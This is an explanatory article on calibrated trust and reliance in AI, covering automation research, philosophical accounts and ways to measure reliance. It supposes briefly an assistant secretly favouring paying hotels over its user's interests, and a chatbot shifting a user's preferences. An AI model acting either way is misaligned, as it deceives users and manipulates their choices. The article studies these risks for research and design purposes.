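# Appropriate trust in AI: when people should rely on it, whether showing uncertainty helps, and what regulators could require

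## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Appropriate trust in AI is trust that matches what a system can do. People can trust a system too much and act on its mistakes, or trust it too little and miss help it could have given them. Engineers and psychologists studied both problems in autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls long before the question arose for AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. Much of it comes by way of *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review that begins with real failures of both kinds.

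### A cruise ship and a paper mill

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard, under an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. The following night the ship ran onto a shoal off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the GPS antenna cable had separated enough to cut off the signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on its screen,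 in a chart room behind the main console. The autopilot's software did not check the marker that flagged the data as invalid, so it kept steering by the estimate while the wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west.

The officers' routine checks could not reveal the error. They plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but used coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plot was bound to agree with the display. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but both now came from the same speed and heading instruments, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. On the last evening, the chief officer assumed that a radar echo was the buoy he was expecting, without seeing the buoy. The next officer on watch told the master he had seen the following buoy, though he had not, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights that should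 not have been visible from the proper route, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the officer did not act on either report. The NTSB concluded that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". It found that nobody noticed the error for more than 34 hours (Lee and See's shorter account says 24).

It is unclear how much of this was trust. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance first in its statement of probable cause, followed by the cruise line's poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him. The investigators also thought that three and a half years of good service from the GPS may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. That is a plausible inference from testimony, but nobody had measured how the officers felt about the machine.

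Lee and See illustrate the opposite failure with Shoshana Zuboff's field research in the 1980s, in mills that were moving from manual to computerised control. Some operators rejected the automated controllers, which reduced the gains the controllers could have brought. They had judged a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire, and one told Zuboff: "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's book, describes a "crisis of trust" among pulp-mill workers who were unsure what the symbols on their screens meant or what pressing a button did. An engineer explained that when they saw a dash on the screen, they had to picture a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

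There is less evidence from the mills than from the ship, probably because idle controllers don't prompt inquiries. When a liner runs aground, investigators arrive with subpoenas and log printouts, but an idle controller only reduces output slightly each day. The operators also had some reason to leave the controllers idle, since the new controls had removed the cues they used to check the plant.

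### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude of expecting an agent, whether human or machine, to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system says or does. The most widely used definition when they wrote, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, instead made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Some writers went further and equated trust with being at risk.

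Lee and See separate these concepts using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust, in this model, is an attitude. If "trust" meant using a system, every change in use would count as a change in trust, even one caused by a heavy workload or by the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

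A person can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to switch it on, but not have enough time to set it up before they need to act. A driver in an unfamiliar city at night may keep following a navigation device that has already led to two closed roads, because they have no map and no better idea of where to go.

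Lee and See review experiments that show the same gap. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people were more likely to disregard an automated aid than a human one, although similar participants said they preferred the automated aid. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general readiness to trust automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. High scorers caught 53.4% of the system's failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, although one would expect more trusting people to be less careful. A trust questionnaire is therefore poor evidence of how well someone will use a system, and researchers have to measure reliance by observing what people do.

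Trust can still affect how people behave. Lee and Moray studied operators of a simulated plant who could switch between manual and automatic control, and modelled their trust and reliance over time. Their equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how much the operators relied on the automation. This is a strong link, but the operators could choose freely at every moment, and attitudes probably show most clearly in behaviour under those conditions.

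Reliance also affects trust. People learn what a system can do mainly by using it, so an operator who is slightly wary at first may never switch it on and never find out that it works. Someone slightly more willing uses it, sees it work, and trusts it more. Small initial differences in trust can eventually lead one operator to do everything by hand and another to automate everything.

### Misuse, disuse and the biases behind them

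The standard names for the two failures, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Writers on AI more often say overreliance and underreliance, meaning that people follow a system more, or less, than is appropriate.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the word "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard to the effect on the people who remain. The Royal Majesty case involved some abuse as well. The installer never connected the GPS receiver to a loud external alarm, although the receiver had a switch for one. The navigation system's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest in the task.

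Disuse often begins with false alarms, and can result more from the rarity of the fault than from the operator's attitude. Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of normal readings, and a fault occurs once in 1,000 readings. In 100,000 readings there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will catch 99 of them. It will also go off in 999 of the 99,900 normal readings, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. An operator who correctly learns that most alarms are false and stops responding will miss nearly every fault the alarm catches.

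The best-known mechanism of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. It can lead a person to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission), such as a spell-checker's mistaken correction, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission), such as a misspelling the spell-checker failed to underline. The officers of the Royal Majesty made an error of omission when they waited for an alarm that could not sound.

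People can make errors of commission that they would not expect of themselves. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Errors of omission depend heavily on what else a person has to do. Lee and See report that people whose only task was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures, while people who had several tasks and a highly reliable system caught far fewer. To test whether inexperience or an unrealistic number of faults explained the results, researchers repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with rare faults, and the results held. Handing the task back to people for ten minutes of manual control substantially improved their detection of later failures.

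A missed failure does not by itself prove misuse, however. Checking takes time and attention, so a sensible person with other duties will check a very reliable system only now and then, and will miss some failures. Neville Moray, whose argument Lee and See cite, held that monitoring this way can be optimal because it balances the time and attention spent checking against the chance of finding a failure. Anyone who calls a case overreliance needs to show that the person should have checked, given what they knew beforehand.

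Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. People tend to forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's, even when the algorithm makes fewer of them. This may be partly because they expect machines to be perfect. Lee and See cite evidence that this expectation leads people to stop using an aid once they find that it makes mistakes. Aversion overlaps with disuse but is not the same. The operator with the unreliable alarm disuses it but may have no prejudice against machines, and someone who ignores a bad algorithm out of prejudice shows aversion but has made no practical mistake. Some experiments have found that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, which researchers call algorithm appreciation, and the overall results are mixed.

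### Two things called calibration

In machine learning, calibration is a property of a model. Many models attach a confidence figure to each answer, and a model is calibrated if those figures match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. In research on trust, Lee and See use calibration to mean the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. They draw a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, where calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below.

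A model can be well calibrated when a person's trust in it is not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model reads 100 X-rays. It reports 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 45 right, then reports 60% confidence on the other 50 and gets 30 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, and it is right 75 times in all. But a doctor who never sees the confidence figures, or ignores them, may come to think the model is hardly ever wrong. That doctor's trust would be badly calibrated despite the model's accurate confidence figures.

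Now suppose a different model reports 99% confidence on every X-ray and also gets 75 out of 100 right. Its stated confidence is far too high. But a doctor who has spent a year comparing its readings with the eventual diagnoses may still have learned to expect one error in four and to treat its readings accordingly. The doctor's trust then matches the model's accuracy, even though the model's stated confidence does not.

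Model calibration is also easier to check than trust calibration, because it needs only a list of confidence figures and outcomes. If a doctor rates their trust in a system at five out of seven, no percentage of correct readings corresponds to that five, so a researcher who wants to say that trust "matches" capability has to decide what would count as a match.

Good calibration in both senses does not tell people which of an AI's answers to rely on. If a model reports 75% confidence on every X-ray and gets 75 of 100 right, it is calibrated, and so is a doctor who expects it to be right three times in four. But the doctor still does not know which readings to doubt. Knowing that requires discrimination, the ability to tell the cases where the AI should be followed from those where it should not. The officers of the Royal Majesty were roughly right about how reliable their GPS had been over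 three and a half years, but misjudged it on the voyage they were on. Lee and See therefore treat calibration as one of three dimensions of appropriate trust, along with resolution and specificity.

Most of the people in this early research were operators, such as pilots and plant workers, who used one machine for a known purpose. Researchers then asked the same questions about classifiers, which suggest a diagnosis or a credit decision while a professional makes the final choice, and later about chatbots and agents that carry out whole tasks. Members of the public use chatbots and agents for almost anything, usually without training. In 2004 Lee and See already cited researchers who expected trust to matter more as computers changed from tools into software agents. Lee and See also noted that people may credit a machine with motives once it takes on human traits such as speech.

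## Theories of when trust in AI is appropriate

Researchers agree that trust in AI should be appropriate, but they disagree about what makes it so. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered work from 2012 to mid-2022 and found no single definition. Papers used the terms calibrated, warranted, justified and meaningful trust, sometimes for the same idea and sometimes for different ones. Much of this work builds on Lee and See, who judged trust by how closely it matches what a system can do. Later writers have objected that trust can match capability by luck, that a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, that a capable system may serve someone else's interests, and that many decisions have no right answer to measure capability against.

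### Trust that follows capability

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's capability, but it can match on average and still be too high or too low in almost every case. Lee and See therefore added resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. Resolution is poor when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust.

Suppose a translator uses one program for four languages and gives it 100 sentences in each. It gets 98 right in Spanish, 90 in German, 70 in Turkish and 42 in Finnish, or 75% overall. She expects it to get 78, 76, 74 and 72 right, which also averages 75%. Her trust in the program as a whole is therefore calibrated, and she even ranks the languages correctly. But she expects a gap of only 6 points between the best and worst languages, when the actual gap is 56. If she has time to check half the sentences,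 she will probably spread her checks evenly, because all four languages look about equally risky to her. Assuming she spots every error in the sentences she checks, she can expect to catch 50 of the 100 errors. If she had instead checked all the Turkish and Finnish sentences, she would have caught 88.

Trust has functional specificity when a person holds separate expectations for separate functions of a system. The translator's trust has some of this, because she keeps a figure for each language, but a colleague who trusted "the program" to be right three times in four would have none. Trust has temporal specificity when it changes as the system's capability changes, over time or from one situation to another. The officers of the Royal Majesty lacked this because they relied on their GPS's past record.

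People seem better at judging which parts of a system to trust (functional specificity) than at adjusting their trust as the system changes over time (temporal specificity). In experiments with simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But trust kept falling for some time after a fault, and recovered only gradually once the fault had gone. Lee and See also report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. This seems reasonable, because an operator can work around a constant fault. A more worrying finding is that people check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust may keep growing even while the system occasionally fails.

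Lee and See wanted trust to rest on three kinds of knowledge about a system, which they took from earlier work by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Knowing one of these helps a person infer the others. If the translator learns that her program's Finnish came mostly from parliamentary records, she can guess that it will struggle with slang before she sees it fail. Trust based on several of these kinds of knowledge also tends to be sturdier than trust based on a good record alone.

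The account is useful because it separates problems that need different remedies. Someone with poor calibration needs to know the system's overall record, someone with poor resolution needs that record broken down by type of case, and someone whose trust lags needs a signal when conditions change. But good information may not change what people do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved users' sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

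Purpose is the weakest part of the account. Between people, trust of this kind depends on loyalty, benevolence and shared values, which Lee and See call the most central elements of trust. They also concede that automation has no intentions and only embodies those of its designers. An operator who trusts a machine's purpose is therefore trusting its designers, whom the operator has probably never met. Lee and See also say little about how trust and capability come to match.

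### Trust for the right reason

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust in an AI system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. It is not enough for the trust to match the system's capability. In a case like the one they use, a user trusts a diagnostic program because it has a clean, fast interface. The program may also be very accurate, since a company with a large budget can usually afford both a good interface and a good model. The user's trust then matches the program's capability only because the same budget paid for the interface and the model, so the trust is not warranted.

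Trust that is correct only by luck fails this test because it would continue even if the program got worse. The company could swap in a cheaper, less accurate model behind the same interface, and the user would still trust it. Trust based on the program's accuracy would fall when the accuracy fell. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

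Jacovi and colleagues also argue that people trust an AI system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if the person believes that the model is capable of keeping it and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does. Trust on this definition requires the person to see some risk, so an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. A contract may concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment, and someone can reasonably trust a system on one and distrust it on another. For example, the psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom they quote, was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents well and crash on long ones.

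A model that is poor overall can still be useful under a narrow contract. Suppose a credit-scoring model is correct for only half of all applicants, no better than a coin toss. If it is correct for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, a loan officer who learns this can trust it on salaried applicants. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct really means trusting that one can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, which is close to Lee and See's idea of resolution.

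Trust in a model can be warranted in two ways. A person may understand how the model actually reasons and find that this fits their idea of good reasoning, much as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Or the person may rely on the model's observed behaviour, as a patient may trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The first way requires the person to have some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like, even if the model is simple. The second works only if the test cases resemble the cases the person will later face.

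Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The result depends on when the model is changed and what people get to see. Suppose a patient trusts a program because a regulator tested it. If an experimenter secretly damages the program afterwards, the patient's trust will not change, so it will look unwarranted. But if the program had been that bad from the start, it would have failed the regulator's test, and the patient would never have trusted it. Their definition allows the second comparison, since it requires only that some change in the model could in theory have changed the trust, but the first is much easier to run as an experiment. Jacovi and colleagues call methods for checking warrant underdeveloped.

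Trust can also have the right cause and still be too high or too low. If someone's trust rises and falls with a model's accuracy but always stays 20 points too high, it passes the causal test, but they will still follow too many wrong answers. Warrant is therefore better understood as adding to calibration than as replacing it.

### Trust or only reliance

Many philosophers would deny that either of these accounts is about trust. Annette Baier, who started much of the modern debate in 1986, held that when we trust people, we accept that they could show us ill will but do not expect them to. On this widely held view, trust is reliance plus something more, such as a belief in the other person's goodwill or commitment. We rely on a stool to hold our weight, but we do not feel betrayed if it breaks. An AI system has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so on this view people can rely on it but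 cannot trust it. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis apply this argument to voice assistants in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* and call the usual talk of trust in them misplaced.

Philosophers have never agreed on what trust requires beyond reliance, which is a problem for the sceptics. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, finds counterexamples to each proposed requirement. Richard Holton's confidence trickster relies on the goodwill of his victims but does not trust them. A small child trusts a parent without rationally assessing the parent's abilities. Colleagues may trust each other's competence and care little about each other's motives. If trust between people has no settled definition, it is hard to prove that machines cannot meet its requirements.

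Another reply is that people do trust AI, whether or not "trust" is the right word. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, the expectation that a system will work, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. Both affect what people accept. Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because the weapons seem less moral. This evidence describes how people think and talk about AI, but it cannot show that they are right. Everett and colleagues allow that "trust in AI" may, strictly speaking, be a conceptual mistake.

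Some papers take a position in between. *Caveat usor* (2023) grants the sceptics that some forms of trust require feelings and motives that current AI systems lack. But it argues that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude, in which a person has stopped asking whether a thing is doing its job, and that people can take this attitude to a machine. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues agree that AI systems have no motives that could let people down. They argue that "reliance" does not fit either, because in philosophy it suggests regular, predictable behaviour, which complex AI systems often do not show. They think the word "trust" is justified where people have to act under this much uncertainty.

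Building on work by Mariarosaria Taddeo and by Michele Loi and colleagues, Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees, rather than as a rival to it. In this account, the less people monitor what they rely on, the more they trust it. Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob relies on the system appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. But before each decision he reads the system's documentation, compares it with the latest research and asks colleagues for second opinions, and he has even had an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues rely on the system just as appropriately with far less checking, so they trust it more than he does.

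In the model that Ferrario adopts from Loi and colleagues, trust rises with the gain a person expects from relying on the system and falls with the resources the person spends on monitoring it. So even if the hospital requires everyone to make certain checks, Bob's trust can grow as he becomes more confident that the system will succeed.

Ferrario argues that defining trust as reliance with little monitoring and high confidence removes a circularity in the usual advice to calibrate trust to trustworthiness. That advice assumes we know what makes a system worthy of trust, when we have no agreed account of what trust in AI is. Under this definition, a trustworthy system is one whose actual capabilities give people good reason to rely on it without much checking. Researchers can also count checks more easily than they can measure attitudes.

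People who don't check an AI system's output may not always trust it. A nurse with forty patients and no time to check will look much like one who trusts the system completely. Lee and See could tell the two apart because they treated trust as an attitude that may or may not lead to less checking. Ferrario has to distinguish them by their confidence, but concedes that the model needs a better account of how people form that confidence and that nobody has yet tested the model systematically.

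These views have different implications for design. If the sceptics are right, a designer should avoid anything that invites people to treat the system as a companion, publish its failure rates as for any other instrument, and make clear which people answer for its mistakes. If people will trust AI anyway, the designer also has to consider which kind of trust a product attracts, since a warm manner may win moral trust that the system cannot deserve. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, ask how to protect users from such deceptive appeals for trust. If trust is reliance without monitoring, the main task is to make checking easy and show people where they can safely stop. Reading a two-minute explanation would then lower trust at first, but would be worthwhile if it saved more than two minutes of checking later.

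These recommendations can conflict. Manzini and colleagues suggest that an AI tutor might reasonably seem friendly, provided pupils do not form false beliefs about its abilities or its loyalties, because friendliness may make them more willing to work with it. A strict sceptic would presumably remove the friendliness.

### Whose interests the system serves

The accounts so far mostly concern systems that do one job, such as reading an X-ray or scoring a loan. Manzini and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, wrote about assistants that plan and act for a user across many areas of life. They argue that trust in such an assistant must rest on both competence, meaning that it can do what it is supposed to do, and alignment, meaning that it acts in line with the user's values and interests. Both requirements also apply to the developer, which must have the ability, motives and commitments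 to build a capable and aligned assistant.

Their travel example shows why competence is not enough. A developer designs an assistant to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access, but the user thinks of it as something like a trusted friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes. Every booking may be valid, for the right dates and within budget, so the user will find no mistakes. The longer this goes on, the better the assistant's record looks and the more the user trusts it, although it has never done what the user really wanted. Judging the assistant by Lee and See's performance and process would not reveal the problem unless the user knew about the payments.

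An assistant can also be misaligned by accident, when a well-meaning developer trains it poorly. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant fine-tuned (trained further for a particular job) on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss illnesses. The assistant might give advice that sounds convincing but that no doctor would endorse.

Jacovi and colleagues' model covers only part of this case. In their terms, "book what suits me best" is a contract, and an assistant that favours paying hotels cannot keep it. But the assistant fails because of the company's incentives, and their model leaves out trust in the developer. They class that as indirect trust between people and say that their notion of warrant does not apply to it. Manzini and colleagues treat trust in the developer as half of the problem.

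Users seem to judge a system partly by who made it. Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping ran four randomised experiments on how trust in an AI system's creator carries over to the system. More trust carried over when the creator could steer the system, and less when the user could steer it or when it acted autonomously. This makes sense because the creator's character matters more when the creator is in control, but trust in the system can still be misplaced if the user has misjudged the creator.

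For this reason, Manzini and colleagues want evidence from three places. Developers should test the assistant itself, including how people behave when using it, and keep monitoring it after release. The company should publish commitments that others can check, and set up review bodies and testing teams independent of the people building the product. Outside bodies such as regulators and auditors should check the company. Manzini and colleagues doubt that the company's own measures will be enough, because its commercial interests may compete with its users' interests and it may have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret. They worked for a company that makes assistants, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this point.

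They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a company betraying its customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars did well in official tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions during it. The results were therefore poor evidence of how much the cars polluted on the road, and buyers would have needed to know something about the company to see why.

Manzini and colleagues start from the philosophical view that people need trust only where they lack evidence. A patient at an unfamiliar hospital knows nothing about the doctors' motives, but can be confident in their qualifications and in the law. If auditors and regulators did their jobs well enough, users could rely on AI assistants in much the same way and would have less need to trust them. Manzini and colleagues think some uncertainty would always remain, because the assistants are complex and act with some autonomy.

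These theories leave open the hard questions of how much testing is enough to justify trust and whose interests an assistant should serve, since what a user wants may harm the user or somebody else. An assistant that helps a man hide his gambling debts from his wife is aligned with his wishes, but whether it is trustworthy may depend on who is supposed to trust it. In practice, a user also may not know which company the evidence should be about, because one company may train the underlying model and another may build the assistant on top of it.

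### Decisions without a right answer

Calibration also requires that someone can tell, at least afterwards, whether the system was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this is impossible for many decisions. They use decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, one can list all the options, the possible states of the world and their consequences, even if some of the probabilities are unknown. In a large-world problem, one cannot make this list because some of it is unknowable or because the goals are unclear. Benk and Sokol think that calibration works for small worlds, and that researchers have applied it to large ones without checking whether its assumptions still hold.

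Their main example is a hiker who reaches a fork in a trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. By the usual measures the hiker's reliance was appropriate, because the tool was right and the hiker followed it, but few people would say that the decision went well.

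Benk and Sokol identify three things that calibration presupposes, and the hiking example supports some of them better than others. One is a known right answer. Anyone with a map can check which path is shorter, but nobody can say in advance which path will avoid an injury. Even afterwards, nobody knows whether the hiker would have been injured on the other path.

Another is a fixed decision frame, meaning a settled list of options and aims. The example is strongest here because the tool compared only left with right, while the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, looked for higher ground or called a more experienced hiker. The hiker also probably cared more about getting home safely than quickly. Perfectly calibrating the hiker's trust in the tool's answer would not have added the other options to the comparison.

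Calibration also assumes a stable benchmark. Benk and Sokol worry about systems that change what a person wants. The example does not illustrate this because, as they acknowledge, the length of a path does not change. Suppose instead that someone asks a chatbot whether to accept a better-paid job in another city, and comes to care more about money during the conversation. By the end, the advice may fit the person's preferences well, partly because it has changed them. A researcher judging the advice has to choose between the person's earlier and current preferences.

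A defender of calibration could say that the hiker trusted the tool with the wrong thing. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the tool's contract was to find the shorter path, which it did. Lee and See would say that the hiker's trust lacked functional specificity, because it extended from distances to safety. A hiker who trusted the tool only about distances would have kept thinking about the storm. This is a fair answer to part of the case, but it does not settle how far the hiker should trust a tool that answers the broader question of what to do now, because that question has no known rate of right answers for trust to match.

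Benk and Sokol also reject the reply that calibration only needs a better formal definition. Guo and colleagues, for example, define reliance using statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol answer that this assumes known utilities (numerical values for each outcome), a user who updates beliefs rationally and an optimal decision to compare with. These are small-world assumptions, so the definition works only once someone has settled what the problem is. They also criticise Hullman and colleagues, who found that many experiments on AI-assisted decisions do not fully specify the decision problem, and concluded that studies without a framework of utilities cannot support rigorous claims about how people ought to decide. Benk and Sokol think this standard would exclude the settings that matter most.

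Their answer is mostly convincing. Anyone can add tree cover, the chance of a fall and the option of waiting to the model after the accident, and the calculation might then favour waiting, but a formula for reliance does not identify those factors beforehand. The formal approach still has many uses. Whether an X-ray shows COVID-19, for example, has a definite answer, even if it comes later, and a hospital would be foolish to stop measuring how often its doctors follow a wrong reading.

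Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people work out what they are deciding and how to decide it, instead of treating calibration as a general goal. They point out that following a recommendation is a form of delegation, which is only one of several strategies for making a hard choice. The hiker might instead have followed a rule set beforehand, such as turning back at the first thunder, or have gone a short way down one path and then reconsidered. A tool could suggest such strategies, or ask what the hiker most wanted to avoid. Benk and Sokol offer no experiments showing that such tools would improve people's decisions, and they admit that improvement would be hard to judge. If a decision is judged by how a person reached it, then a hiker who thought carefully and still ended up with a head injury decided well, which they expect most people to find absurd.

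The same person may bring both kinds of problem to the same system within minutes. An 82-year-old woman can ask a chatbot for the usual dose of a drug, then ask whether she should have a hip operation. Researchers can check the dose and any survival rates the chatbot quotes for the operation. But whether she should have it depends on what she wants from the next few years, which she may still be deciding.

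## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

Most experiments on reliance use tasks with a known answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake, rather than questions like the one about the hip operation. Researchers can then check whether a person was right to follow the AI. They still disagree about how to count the mistakes, and they use three kinds of measure. The simplest kind records only whether people accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. The other two, relative reliance and technology dominance, also record what people thought before they saw the AI's answer.

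Suppose an insurance examiner has to decide whether each of 100 claims is fraudulent, with help from an AI that answers yes or no.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner right | 50 | 15 |
| Examiner wrong | 25 | 10 |

The AI judges 75 claims correctly, and the examiner, working alone, would judge 65 correctly. They disagree on 40. She takes the AI's answer in 75% of those disagreements, but she cannot tell when it is likely to be right. On average, she ends up judging 72.5 claims correctly: the 50 that both get right, 18.75 where she rightly takes the AI's answer, and 3.75 where she rightly keeps her own.

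### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

On the simple view, accepting a wrong answer from the AI is overreliance, rejecting a right one is underreliance, and any other outcome is appropriate reliance. To measure this, a researcher needs only the AI's answer, the person's final answer and the correct answer. On average, the examiner accepts 21.25 of the AI's 25 wrong answers (overreliance) and rejects 6.25 of its 75 right ones (underreliance).

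But she would have got ten of those claims wrong without AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that the simple view cannot distinguish advice that changed someone's mind from advice that agreed with them. They think the difference matters ethically. A doctor who abandons a correct cancer diagnosis because of an AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed the cancer anyway.

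Under the simple view, whether a decision was good also depends on how it turned out. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast. Even if it stays dry, taking the umbrella may have been the best choice given the forecast. Similarly, someone who follows an AI that is right nine times in ten will sometimes follow a wrong answer, and under the simple view each of those cases counts as overreliance.

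### Answers before and after advice

To find out what advice changes, Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's answer, then let them revise their own. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the names that each family of measures gives them:

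| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Simple view | Schemmer and colleagues | Technology dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | – | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | – | beneficial underreliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial overreliance |
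| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | – | detrimental underreliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate | – | beneficial reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four outcomes in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell from these whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They use the other four to calculate two rates:

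- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The examiner's relative AI reliance is 18.75 ÷ 25, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 3.75 ÷ 15, or 0.25. A perfect score would be 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach it, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could spot. If all its errors were like that, it would be best to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever was more accurate on average. Judging case by case can improve on that only when some of the errors are recognisable.

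Schemmer and colleagues use complementary performance to judge how much reliance is appropriate, which the two rates don't show. Reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI together score higher than either would alone. The examiner fails this test because 72.5 is less than 75. The test is blunt, because someone can improve a great deal with an AI's help and still fail it.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people, who each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. People who saw only the AI's answers had a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72. The researchers interpreted the 0.30 as severe underreliance and the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

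These people switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 28% of the cases where it misled them. They seem to have barely distinguished good advice from bad, and mostly kept their first answers. (The rates for following right advice and rejecting wrong advice add up to 1 for anyone who follows both kinds equally often, as they do for the examiner.) They also seem to have had little reason to follow the AI more, since it did no better than chance on these reviews. A group that also saw which words had influenced the AI did slightly better, with rates of 0.39 and 0.69, but neither group achieved complementary performance.

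### Technology dominance

Measures of technology dominance are based on how much an AI changes people's decisions and whether it improves them. The term dates to a 1998 article by Arnold and Sutton on decision aids, and Federico Cabitza and colleagues later developed a set of measures from the idea. Cabitza also co-wrote *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), which extends the set.

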